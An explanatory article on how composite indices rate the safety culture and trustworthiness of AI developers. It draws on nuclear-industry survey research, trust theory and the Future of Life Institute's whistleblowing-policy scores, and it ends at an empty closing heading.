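# Composite indices of safety culture and trustworthiness at AI developers

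## What safety culture, trustworthiness and trust mean

A composite index of safety culture or trustworthiness is a single score for how well an organisation handles safety, or for how much others can rely on it. Its compilers collect observable facts about the organisation, turn each into a number and combine the numbers by a stated rule. Several groups now publish such indices for AI developers, the companies that train and release advanced AI models. The best known are the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which mainly scores safety practice; SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on severe risks from their models; and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores disclosure. Safety culture is at most a small component of these indices.

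People want indices because AI developers make most of their safety decisions in private. Managers decide how long to test a model before release, whether one researcher's warning justifies a delay, and how much computing power the safety team gets. Outsiders rarely see these decisions, but many have to judge the organisations that make them. Regulators must decide which developers to examine first, and recruits must decide whether to accept an offer. Investors want to know how likely a costly accident is, and forecasters want to know how much to rely on a promise to hold back a dangerous model. All of them depend on indirect evidence such as published policies, staff conduct, and promises kept or broken. What they can learn from a score depends first on what it measures, and people often confuse safety culture, trustworthiness and trust.

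### Safety culture and safety climate

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The term caught on, but its meaning stayed open and nobody had explained how to assess it. INSAG tried to settle both matters in INSAG-4, published by the IAEA as *Safety Culture* (1991). It defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in an organisation and its people, that make safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance". One part of safety culture is what management sets up, namely clear lines of responsibility, enough staff, and a policy that puts safety above production schedules when the two conflict. The other part is how people at every level respond to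 it.

In any industry, safety culture is the shared priorities and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. An organisation's conduct reveals little about those priorities when there is no such conflict.

INSAG expected every organisation that read its description of safety culture to reply that it already worked this way. Because attitudes are intangible, the group proposed judging them by their "tangible manifestations", which is the idea behind every later index. The evidence it suggested included whether bonuses depend on output alone, whether staff follow the procedure when a quicker method is available, how many maintenance jobs are outstanding, and how long safety systems have been out of service. INSAG warned that good practices are insufficient if people carry them out mechanically, and that the long list of questions in the appendix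 was an aid to self-examination, unsuitable as a yes/no checklist. An outsider who ticks off a developer's policies is therefore using INSAG's idea in a way the group advised against.

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) applied the nuclear approach to AI developers. They describe how IAEA review teams assess a plant by watching operations on site, reading documents, interviewing and surveying staff, and reviewing the organisation's past decisions. Wasil and colleagues suggest that regulators could require AI developers to present evidence of their safety culture, or to score well enough in a similar independent assessment. People who compile an index from outside have little of this access beyond what a developer volunteers.

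Safety climate is a narrower concept than safety culture. It is what staff say, at a given time, about the priority their organisation gives to safety. *Safety Climate in Organizations* (Griffin and Curcuruto, 2016) reserves "culture" for the underlying assumptions and values that guide behaviour, which people find harder to inspect in themselves, and treats climate as the more visible part that a survey can measure. Researchers therefore assess climate by questionnaire and culture by observation and interview (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2018). However, Griffin and Curcuruto point out that numerous studies of safety culture used climate questionnaires, so a published "culture score" may only summarise what employees said at one time.

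### Trustworthiness, trust and transparency

Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make an organisation deserve to be relied on. Management researchers commonly use the account in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). Earlier writers had proposed between one and ten such qualities, and the paper argues that most of their lists reduce to ability, benevolence and integrity.

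Ability means skill within a particular domain. A developer's staff may be very good at training models but inexperienced at protecting them from theft, so it makes little sense to call the company competent without saying at what. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who relies on you, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means holding to principles that person finds acceptable. According to Mayer and colleagues, evidence for it includes consistent past conduct and a match between words and actions. Consistency is not enough, however, because a firm that consistently pursued profit at all costs would still lack integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejected that principle.

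The three qualities can vary separately, and each is a matter of degree. Mayer and colleagues illustrate this with an employee looking for a mentor. A senior manager may know the company thoroughly and always keep her word but feel no attachment to the employee, who would then be unwise to confide his mistakes to her. A kind manager who does not understand the company could damage the employee's career while trying to help. A serious shortfall in any one quality can undermine trust.

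Trust is an attitude held by the party relying on the developer. Mayer and colleagues define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. It depends partly on who is trusting, since some people trust much more readily than others. An opinion poll about AI developers therefore measures trust and may reveal little about which developers deserve it. Trust is also different from finding someone predictable. Employees can predict how a boss who always "shoots the messenger" will react, so they keep bad news to themselves. People can also cooperate without trust when one side fears punishment, so if a developer behaves well only under threat of a fine, its behavior is mostly evidence about the regulator.

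The model was designed for one individual's trust in another, so applying it to a company takes some care. Benevolence in particular is hard to attribute to a firm with thousands of employees and a public it never meets. One of the model's propositions, offered as a hypothesis to test, does carry over well. It is that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when people can learn about it from third parties and from the record, and that benevolence matters more once the parties have dealt with each other. Most outsiders never get beyond the early stage with an AI developer. If the hypothesis is correct, kept and broken promises will weigh heavily in how outsiders judge these companies.

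Transparency, the extent to which an organisation discloses what it does, is another separate concept. It can partly replace trust, since an outsider who can check more has to take less on faith. But it does not make the organisation trustworthy, because a developer could fully and honestly disclose that it released a model without testing it.

### Inferring a trait from its traces

A diner who wants to know whether a restaurant's kitchen is clean usually cannot walk in and look. For the diner, the cleanliness of the kitchen is a latent trait, a property that one has to infer from its signs. The state of the toilets, the waiters' hands and the date on the hygiene certificate are proxy indicators, observable facts that serve as evidence of the trait. Suppose the diner gives them 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 and decides that the toilets should count for half the total, the hands for 30 per cent and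 the certificate for 20. These shares are the weights, and the composite index is

0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.6.

Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or another rater makes it. Validity is how far it reflects the trait it is supposed to measure. If two friends both give a restaurant 7.6 on every visit while the kitchen is filthy, their index is reliable but has no validity. If their scores differed wildly, neither friend could claim to track the kitchen closely. An owner who learns what diners look at can also raise the score by cleaning the toilets without cleaning the kitchen.

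Large organisations have made the same mistake as the two friends. Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, recounts the investigation of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had relied heavily on rates of individual injury to judge its safety performance, but even an accurate count of slips and falls may be a poor guide to the chance of an explosion. Because the rates were improving, the company's leaders wrongly concluded that they also had the risks in the plant's design and management under control.

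*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies the lessons of industrial disasters to AI, describes a second case. Developers of a model for allocating health care used past costs as a proxy for how ill each patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers were explicitly worried about bias. Repeating the measurement would not have exposed the problem, because the error ran in the same direction every time.

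### Three hard cases

A developer can have an excellent policy on raising concerns, with confidential channels and a ban on retaliation, and still have a poor safety culture if staff don't use the policy because the last person who did lost her project. Anyone who scores only documents will give this company full marks. In the foreword to the IAEA's nuclear safety report *INSAG-15* (2002), Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, called formal systems essential and winning the workforce's commitment equally important. Without that commitment, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Safety culture*, people ignore hazards they know about because speaking up is unlikely to lead to action and may be unwelcome. The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, advised investigators to look for conflicts between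 an organisation's stated values and its actual conduct, because these conflicts reveal its deeper assumptions. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison because they rarely see the conduct.

A policy for raising concerns may change nothing even if staff use it. Kroll and colleagues stress that being allowed to raise a concern is different from having it heeded. Before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that cold weather raised the risk of failure, but managers went ahead with the launch.

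Suppose a developer publishes almost nothing, but its engineers test thoroughly and stop work when they are unsure. It deserves a low score for transparency, but that score would be misleading as a measure of its safety culture. Outsiders still have good reason to withhold their trust, because they cannot tell this developer from one that is secretive and careless. Secrecy is also weak evidence of a poor safety culture. INSAG counted openness in safety matters among the signs of corporate commitment, and Silbey cites Scott Sagan's archival study of American nuclear weapons, which found that rivalry between military groups and fear of publicity about near misses kept information from circulating, so that officers learned nothing from one incident to the next. However, some of that secrecy was internal, and a developer that is closed to journalists might be quite frank internally. On balance,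 an outsider should lower their estimate of a silent developer's safety culture a little and treat that estimate as much more uncertain.

The last case is a developer that people like and trust but that breaks its promises. Its integrity is low, though its ability may be first-rate and its good will sincere. It could accurately rank near the top of a popularity survey and near the bottom of a register of kept commitments. Which measure matters depends on the decision. Integrity matters for whether the company will honour a pledge to pause and ability for whether it could recognise a dangerous model in time, so an average of the two would not help with either question.

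### Whether culture is a quantity

Susan Silbey, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects the assumption made so far that an organisation can have more or less safety culture. She found more than 2,250 articles that mentioned safety culture between 2000 and 2007, up from 570 in the decade before. Much of this writing treats culture either as a set of attitudes that cause safe behaviour or as a feature that managers can engineer. She argues that sociologists and anthropologists instead use the word to mean a system of meanings and practices that people act within, dispute and remake. On this view, culture is the context of events and cannot be isolated as their cause, let alone engineered.

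Silbey's objection has practical consequences. Researchers who need a number tend to fall back on surveys of individual attitudes, which shifts attention to the workers with the least authority. BP's own inquiry did this when it surveyed attitudes at its plants and cited worker fatigue as a root cause of the Texas City accident. The independent panel traced the fatigue to management, which had relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more people. A single figure also presupposes a uniform culture, whereas Silbey sees groups with competing interests and unequal power. The safety researchers and product managers at an AI developer may well have different norms, in which case an average would describe neither group. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) similarly worry that researchers who narrow culture to "safety culture" risk losing the rigour that made the concept useful.

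Kroll and colleagues apply the objection to AI under the heading "Culture is not an operating system". They argue that managers cannot install a culture and expect it to reduce risk predictably. A culture may permit a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the override holds depends on whether the organisation has decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

A defender of indices can accept most of this and still argue that a regulator needs at least a rough ranking to decide which developer to inspect first. The critics make similar comparisons themselves. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations with strong safety records whose members value maintenance work, treat small irregularities as warnings, and investigate failures to improve the system before they look for someone to blame. If one developer's staff do these things and another's do not, an observer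 can say which is better placed without claiming to have measured a quantity. The nuclear industry also still uses assessment. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*, the agency offers organisations a model for setting goals and measuring progress, although this shows only that practitioners find such tools useful.

The reply works best when one developer does better than another on nearly every indicator. If one handles internal dissent better but the other has more often delayed a risky release, their ranking depends on how the indicators are weighted, which is a judgement about what matters. The reply also does not support the stronger claim that a developer will become safer by raising its score. Compilers who score written frameworks or disclosures can avoid the dispute about culture, but they then have to show that the documents are a guide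 to what the developer does.

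## Asking staff and the public directly

Employees know whether their managers still follow the written policy when a deadline is close, so asking employees is the most direct way to learn about an organisation's priorities. Researchers in many industries do this with safety-climate questionnaires, which some call safety-culture surveys. Pollsters use a similar method to ask the public which companies it trusts, although the public knows far less about those companies than their employees do.

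### How answers become a score

In the American nuclear industry, for example, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, analysed a survey of staff at 63 sites, 97 per cent of the country's operating nuclear plants. Two of them worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the plants, and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry body that owned the data.

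The designers began with 110 statements from industry and IAEA guidance, the NRC's inspection programme, earlier questionnaires and expert advice. Staff rated each one on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or answered that they did not know. The statements included "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" and "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". The survey team got staff lists from the plants, chose about 100 people at random from each site and invited them by email in the summer of 2010. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48 per cent replied, which left 2,876 usable questionnaires, or about 46 per site.

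Morrow and colleagues then used factor analysis to find out what the statements measured. This method looks for groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. If people who agree that managers reward employees for reporting problems also tend to agree that managers provide enough staff, one underlying opinion of management may explain both answers. In a random half of the respondents, the researchers found nine factors, including management commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns, questioning attitude and training quality. Together the nine accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in the answers. The researchers dropped statements that were confusing, repetitive or weakly related to the rest, which left 60. They then checked that the same nine factors fitted the other half of the respondents, because a pattern that arose by chance in the first half would probably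 not recur there.

Researchers also check whether the statements in a scale are consistent with each other, usually with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form,

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r),

where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between them. The full nuclear survey had an alpha of .98, close to the maximum of 1, and the nine factors ranged from .77 to .96. These figures are less impressive than they look, because alpha rises with the number of statements. Sixty statements reach .98 with an average correlation of only about .45. The three statements on training quality were more closely related, at about .54, but their alpha was .78. A designer can therefore raise alpha by adding more statements of the same kind. Nor does a high alpha show that the statements measure safety. Employees who simply like their employer might rate all 60 favourably,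 and their answers would be just as consistent.

An average describes an organisation only if colleagues see it in a similar way. One test of this is the index of within-group agreement:

r_wg = 1 − (variance of colleagues' answers ÷ variance expected from random answers).

If people picked at random from a seven-point scale, the variance would be 4. If the actual variance among colleagues is 1, the agreement index is 1 − 1/4 = .75. In their review of 90 workplace safety studies, Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) accepted averaged answers only when agreement was adequate, and gave .70 as an example of an adequate value.

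A ranking requires differences between organisations as well as agreement within each one, since the staff of every company might agree on the same score. The intraclass correlation compares differences between organisations with differences among colleagues. One version, ICC(1), is roughly the share of the variation in individual answers that lies between organisations. Another, ICC(2), is the reliability of an organisation's average, and researchers usually want it to be at least .70. In the nuclear survey, the overall score and four of the nine factors met that threshold.

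The published analysis of variance gives an estimated ICC(1) of about .06 for the overall score, so about 94 per cent of the variation was among people at the same plant. The plant averages were reliable only because each combined so many answers. ICC(2) uses the same formula as alpha, with respondents in place of statements and ICC(1) in place of r. It is about .73 with 46 respondents per site, but would be only about .37 with ten. If AI developers differed from each other as little as these plants did, a survey would need around 40 respondents per company for its averages to be reliable enough to compare.

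*Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, a conference paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory, describes a specialised safety-culture scale that, at a nuclear plant, failed to distinguish between groups that should have differed.

### What the scores predict in nuclear power

Morrow and colleagues compared each plant's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010, the year of the survey, and again in 2011. The table shows the correlations for seven of these measures. A negative figure means plants with higher scores had fewer problems. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so −.37 corresponds to about 14 per cent.

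| Measure of plant performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −.37* | −.27* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −.27* | −.45* |
| Rate of human error | −.36* | −.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −.11 | −.31* |
| Inspection findings traced to wider weaknesses | −.39* | −.20 |
| Allegations made to the regulator | −.21 | −.36* |
| Rate of staff accidents | .01 | −.25 |

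*Statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

The overall score correlated significantly with six of the 11 measures in 2010 and seven in 2011. Chance would produce about one significant result in 22 tests, so it is a poor explanation for 13. But the pattern was unstable, since only three measures correlated significantly with the score in both years.

The results for shutdowns and chemical impurities are the most convincing, because both are physical facts that staff opinion cannot alter. The inspection findings are weaker evidence, because the NRC regards the categories its inspectors used as related to safety culture, and the questionnaire's designers drew on the same inspection programme for some of their statements. The findings and the questionnaire answers may therefore correlate partly because inspectors and staff were answering similar questions.

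Morrow and colleagues also used all nine factors together to predict each measure. For allegations in 2011, the factors explained 48 per cent of the variation between plants, or 39 per cent after correcting for the number of predictors. For the other ten measures that year, the corrected figure never exceeded 15 per cent. Allegations come largely from the same workforce that filled in the questionnaire, so the factors best predicted another measure based on what staff said.

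The paper cautions that these correlations do not establish a cause. Good funding, for example, might explain both contented staff and clean pipes at a plant. The paper also notes that nobody has established a threshold separating a healthy safety culture from an unhealthy one, so the survey's average score of 5.6 out of 7 cannot be interpreted on its own.

### Injuries in other industries

Christian and colleagues combined results from workplaces including steel mills, hospitals, fishing boats and hair salons. Across individuals, the correlation between a worker's view of the safety climate and accidents or injuries was −.14, based on 27 samples with 27,639 people. Across groups, it was −.39, a figure that Morrow and colleagues trace to six studies. The group result is the relevant one for an index of organisations, but it is based on much less evidence. Both figures are corrected for measurement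 error, so the raw correlations were somewhat weaker.

The correlation between safety climate and injuries was slightly stronger when the injuries came from medical and official records (−.20) than when workers reported them (−.13). It therefore does not seem to arise because workers who are unhappy with their jobs report both a poor climate and more injuries, even though 92 per cent of the safety outcomes at the individual level were self-reported.

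A more serious difficulty is that injuries may affect climate ratings. Staff who have just seen a colleague hurt will probably rate their employer's commitment to safety lower, and many researchers had measured climate after the injuries that it supposedly explained. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies by whether they measured climate before or after the injuries. At the group level, past injuries had a correlation of −.29 with climate measured afterwards (10 samples, 251 observations), and climate had a correlation of −.24 with later injuries (11 samples, 448 observations). Climate therefore predicts injuries slightly less well than injuries predict climate, though Beus and colleagues call the difference very small. An earlier review by Sharon Clarke (2006) found the opposite, but it mixed studies of individuals with studies of groups.

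A climate score therefore contains some information about the future, but it also partly reflects past accidents. This matters a great deal where the worst accident has never happened. Staff at an organisation that has been lucky have no bad experience to lower their ratings, and the part of the score that reflects past harm cannot help predict a new kind of disaster.

The averages also hide wide variation. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation with later injuries could be anywhere from −.65 to .18 depending on the setting, a range that includes zero. Predictions were weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Staff views of management's commitment to safety were the most dependable predictor, with a correlation of −.30 and a range that excluded zero. A short survey should probably include questions about that commitment.

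Beus and colleagues also found that many questionnaires included statements about how dangerous the job was. These statements made the relationship between questionnaire scores and past injuries look stronger, but they don't show how careful the employer is, since a careful employer can hire people for dangerous work such as roofing. A survey of AI developers could make the same mistake if it asked staff how risky their technology was and counted the answers as evidence about the company's conduct.

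### Hospitals

Hospitals should be a good place to test such surveys because harm is common enough to count. Adverse events affect about 10 per cent of hospital patients, according to *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (Vikan, Haugen and colleagues, 2023). One questionnaire, the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, is also well studied; Waterson, Carman and colleagues (2019) reviewed its statistical properties across 62 studies.

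*Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals* used an Arabic translation of that questionnaire with 6,807 staff at 68 hospitals. Staff who rated teamwork in their unit highly were more likely to give a good overall grade for patient safety (odds ratio 1.64, where 1 means no relationship). But their ratings of teamwork were almost unrelated to how many events they had reported (0.97). Feedback about errors was an exception, since staff who rated it highly gave better grades (1.54) and also reported slightly more events (1.17).

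This is weak evidence that the ratings are predictive. The same people gave both the ratings and the grades in one questionnaire, so a generally favourable mood could produce the first result. The number of reported events is also ambiguous, because a high count may mean that more goes wrong or that staff are more willing to admit it.

Neal and Griffin (2006) followed hospital staff over five years. As Morrow and colleagues summarise the study, a group's safety climate predicted how motivated its members were to work safely, and this motivation influenced their behaviour. Safe behaviour predicted accident rates in the following year, but climate did not. If that is right, a climate survey measures something several steps removed from harm, and other events can intervene at each step.

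### Why the answers mislead

Even a well-built questionnaire depends on candid answers, which staff may withhold if they fear reprisal. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an advocacy group, reports that workers at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut and the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were ignored or punished for raising concerns, and that both plants had severe safety problems. Fear distorts a ranking more than ordinary error does, because the more an organisation punishes candour, the more fear inflates its score.

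But fear does not silence everyone. According to the same group, numerous surveys of the NRC's own employees found that an unacceptable share were afraid of reprisal. People who would not complain to a manager may still answer a survey candidly if they believe nobody can identify them. That belief is harder to sustain in a team of six, where someone's job title and length of service may be enough to identify them.

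Fear also distorts the records that researchers use to check their surveys. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. If frightened employees rate their employer highly and also hide their injuries, the survey will appear to predict safety well.

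Loyalty has a similar effect on answers, even without any threat. Employees who believe in their company's mission or own shares in it have reasons to protect its reputation. They may also sincerely see themselves in a good light. In the nuclear survey, statements about personal responsibility for safety averaged 6.54 out of 7, compared with 5.07 for statements about management's commitment. Nearly everyone agreed that they personally took safety seriously, so the answers barely distinguished one plant from another and were only weakly related to performance. Questions about what colleagues and managers do are more useful than those about the respondent's own attitudes.

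Staff at different companies may also apply different standards. An engineer who used to work on aircraft may give a 4 to a testing process that someone from a small software firm would give a 6. If one AI developer recruits mainly from aviation and another mainly from start-ups, the more demanding workforce will make its employer look worse. Adding respondents does not help, because the error affects whole workforces. A survey team could reduce it by asking everyone to rate the same short description of an imaginary company and adjusting for how harshly each workforce rated it.

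Finally, critics may leave before the survey. Suppose a company has 100 employees, of whom 80 would rate its safety climate at 6 and 20 at 3. The average is 5.4. If 15 of the critics resign, the average rises to 5.8, though the company's conduct has not improved. The published figures imply that the averages of the American nuclear plants had a standard deviation of only about 0.2, so the resignations alone could lift a company from the middle of such a ranking to near the top. Including recent leavers in the survey would correct some of this, although people who left in anger may be biased themselves.

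### Asking staff at AI developers

None of the evidence above comes from an AI developer. The closest existing model is the IAEA's assessment of nuclear plants, which Wasil and colleagues suggest regulators could adapt for AI developers. Its reviewers look at leaders' commitment, training, communication, reporting systems, employees' understanding of the risks and the resources given to safety. Staff are well placed to judge some of these, such as whether managers respond when someone reports a problem, but few of them see enough of the budget to judge whether it is sufficient. This is a good reason to combine a survey with interviews and documents, as the IAEA does.

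*Measuring AI Leadership* (Akben and Coyne, 2026) presents a questionnaire for leaders whose teams work with AI in any organisation. Akben and Coyne followed many of the steps described above, using 590 responses to develop their scales and a separate sample of 601 leaders to test them. Some of the scales cover matters that sound relevant, such as whether a leader makes it safe to question an AI system's output, but an AI developer could score well on the questionnaire even if it released dangerous models. One of the two authors also works for a company, Signalead, and the paper sorts its scales into "Signals" for practitioners to use.

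A staff survey comparing AI developers would need their cooperation, or a regulator with the power to demand it. The nuclear survey worked because the plants supplied staff lists, so the survey team could draw a random sample. Without a list, a survey team has to rely on volunteers and cannot tell how much they differ from the rest of the staff. Companies that expect poor results have the most reason to refuse, so a ranking would probably leave out the companies that most need examining.

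Reviews on employer-rating websites avoid this obstacle, but they are a poor substitute. Reviewers are self-selected, an employer can encourage satisfied staff to post, and no one can calculate a response rate. Most of what people write about pay, managers and working hours is only loosely related to safety. A sudden change in what reviewers say about retaliation might justify a closer look, but an average star rating should carry almost no weight in a safety index.

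The small number of AI developers would be a problem even with full cooperation. With 63 nuclear plants, a correlation of about .25 between survey scores and later performance is statistically significant. With eight AI developers, the correlation would have to be about .71 to be significant, far stronger than any correlation between climate and accidents reported above. Even if a survey were as informative at AI developers as it is at nuclear plants, a comparison between companies would probably fail to show it.

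Comparing teams within companies would be more promising. Much of the group-level research in industry took this form, and a large developer has many teams. It would also partly answer Silbey's objection that a single average hides groups with different norms. If product teams reported much more pressure to skip tests than research teams, a manager or regulator would learn more from that difference than from the company's overall score. Whoever runs the survey would have to withhold results for very small teams to protect the people in them.

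### Asking the public and experts

Public polls about AI developers are much easier to run than staff surveys because they need no access to the companies. But most respondents have never sen how any of these companies makes decisions. They know the companies only by reputation, which comes from products, news stories, advertising and other people's opinions, so their answers measure trust rather than trustworthiness.

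A company can rank higher in a poll of public trust simply because more people have heard of it. Suppose that 80 per cent of the public has heard of company A and half of those people trust it, while only 15 per cent has heard of company B but 70 per cent of those people trust it. A poll of the whole public would show 40 per cent trusting A and 10.5 per cent trusting B, even though B is trusted by a larger share of the people who know it. Pollsters can fix this by reporting results only for respondents who recognise each company's name, but they are then comparing different groups of people, and those who have heard of an obscure developer may be unusually enthusiastic about technology.

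Even people who know a company may judge it on the wrong quality. Someone who gets helpful answers from a chatbot learns that its developer can make a useful product, but not whether the developer would delay a profitable release.

Reputation and trustworthiness differ most clearly in when they change. If a developer quietly abandons a safety test, it becomes less trustworthy that day, but its poll rating will not change until someone outside finds out. If a journalist exposes the decision a year later, after the company has restored the test, the rating will fall even though the company's conduct has improved. A larger sample does not solve this problem, because a poll's margin of error describes only how closely the sample matches the opinion of the whole public, which can be wrong.

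Experts' judgement deserves more weight than the public's because experts are less likely to confuse a good product with a careful company and may have read policies that few other people know about. But most experts rely on the same published documents and news reports, so twenty who agree do not provide twenty independent observations. Some also work or have worked for a developer, or receive funding from one. A useful expert survey would publish these connections, ask about specific qualities such as competence in security or a record of keeping promises, and let respondents say that they do not know.

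Public polls are useful for questions about trust, such as whether customers will accept a product or voters will support stricter rules. An index of trustworthiness should leave these polls out, because a developer could raise its score by spending more on advertising.

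## What outsiders can observe about culture at AI developers

Without staff surveys, outsiders have to judge a developer's safety culture from public evidence, such as written policies, resignations, court cases and open letters. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) acknowledges that its focus on practices that can be documented "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It also assumes that official reports are true, because it cannot verify what companies claim.

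How much a public sign reveals depends on how much more common it is at careful developers than at careless ones. Suppose that 90 per cent of developers with a strong safety culture would publish a whistleblowing policy, and that 60 per cent of those with a weak one would do the same. An outsider who started at even odds and then saw such a policy should put the chance of a strong culture at

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60) = 60 per cent,

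which is hardly better than a guess. Now suppose that 30 per cent of the strong group, but only 5 per cent of the weak group, would let former employees criticise them freely. Seeing a developer do this should raise the estimate to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to every indicator below. If a careless company can produce a sign cheaply, many careless companies will.

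### Whistleblowing policies

A whistleblowing policy sets out what employees may report, to whom, and how the company will protect them. Ideally, a good policy would mean that managers want to hear bad news and staff can deliver it safely. The Future of Life Institute rates the policies of nine developers on 29 items. It took most of the items from an international standard for whistleblowing systems (ISO 37002), guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the European Union's whistleblowing directive, and added some of its own about AI. Its raters read published policies, codes of conduct, safety frameworks and the companies' answers to a survey, then score each item from 0 to 10, giving 0 if they find no information on it.

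The items fall into five groups:

- Eight items concern channels and scope. They cover whom the policy protects, how easily those people can find it, what it tells them about going to outside authorities, and whether they can report in several ways. They also cover anonymous two-way communication with investigators, a channel run by an outside firm, a separate route for complaints about senior executives, and the range of matters that staff can report.
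- Seven concern protection: confidentiality, cover for people who go to the media when other routes fail, a list of banned forms of retaliation, a year of monitoring after an investigation, an exception to non-disparagement agreements, tolerance of honest mistakes, and protection for the investigators.
- Five concern investigations: an independent recipient for reports, acknowledgment within seven days, feedback within three months, investigators with enough expertise and resources, and a right of appeal.
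- Five concern the company's checks on its own system: statistics on outcomes, rules for keeping and deleting data, secure case records, training, and outside certification.
- Four are specific to AI. They cover protection for staff who report breaches of the safety framework, who take AI risks to outside safety bodies, who reveal that the company deceived evaluators, regulators or the public, or who report poor risk management and security.

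The table shows the average for each group, recalculated from the item scores, for the five highest-scoring developers.

| Group | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and scope | 8.3 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Protection | 7.0 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Investigations | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Checks on the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| AI-specific | 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
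| Average of the five groups | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Average as published | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral each have a published average of 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai each have 0. For Google, xAI and Mistral, some published group scores do not match the scores of the items in those groups. Google, for example, has 10 on all four AI-specific items but a published group score of 9. Correcting these mismatches puts Google ahead of Anthropic and lowers Mistral's average to 0.1. The order of the top three means very little, since adding up the 29 items gives Google 171 points out of 290, Anthropic 170 and OpenAI 169.

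The leaders have different strengths. OpenAI gets full marks for its deadlines for acknowledging and following up on reports, while Anthropic gets 0. Anthropic gets full marks for anonymous two-way communication and for protecting staff who go to AI safety bodies, while OpenAI gets 0 for both. An employee deciding whether to report something would learn more from these details than from the averages.

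No developer scored any points on five of the items: monitoring after an investigation, outcome statistics, data rules, secure records and outside certification. Outcome statistics would be the most useful to outsiders, because they would show how many staff use the system and how often they suffer retaliation. Publishing them is feasible, since Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish such figures, according to the Future of Life Institute. Without outcome statistics, the scale mostly measures how complete a company's written promises are.

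A company can also have a good whistleblowing policy for reasons other than a good culture. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, two state laws on advanced AI, require developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to protect staff who report catastrophic risks. Bad publicity is another cause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reports that OpenAI published its full policy only after journalists revealed the restrictive terms in its exit agreements. That edition also advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish theirs, so a company that later did so may have been responding to the index.

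Policies are also easy to fake. A lawyer could draft one that satisfies most of the 29 items by working through the ISO standard. Google's high score depends largely on its survey answers to the institute, and the company gets only 2 out of 10 for how accessible its policy is. Keeping the promises is harder, particularly when a complaint threatens a profitable launch.

### Policy and conduct

The Future of Life Institute has a separate indicator for reporting culture and track record. It draws on evidence of whistleblowing cases, non-disparagement agreements, leaders' reactions to dissent, leaks, and departures over safety. The institute describes best practice as having no credible retaliation case in the past 24 months and an anonymous survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its 2026 evidence sheet contains no such survey for any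 of the nine developers, so the expert panel that grades the companies had to rely largely on news reports and legal disputes.

Panel reviewers judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had track records that did not match their policies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the four highest scorers for policy quality. Anthropic is the exception among the leaders, since the evidence sheet lists no publicly reported retaliation case there. But Anthropic is much younger and smaller than Google or Meta, so it has had less opportunity to accumulate such cases.

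The mismatch is clearest at Meta. Its policy scores 10 out of 10 for confidentiality and for its list of banned forms of retaliation. But in 2025, Meta invoked a 2017 non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy who had published a memoir about the company. An emergency arbitration ruling prohibits her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and she faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach.

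Meta scores 0 on the whistleblowing scale's item about exceptions to non-disparagement agreements, which is a warning sign. But the item is one of seven in one of five groups, so it counts for only about 3 per cent of the average. Full marks would have raised Meta's score from 4.7 to 5.0. Someone looking for signs of a poor speak-up culture should read that item on its own, since having many reporting channels does not compensate for a contract that punishes people for talking.

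### Why two scales disagree about xAI

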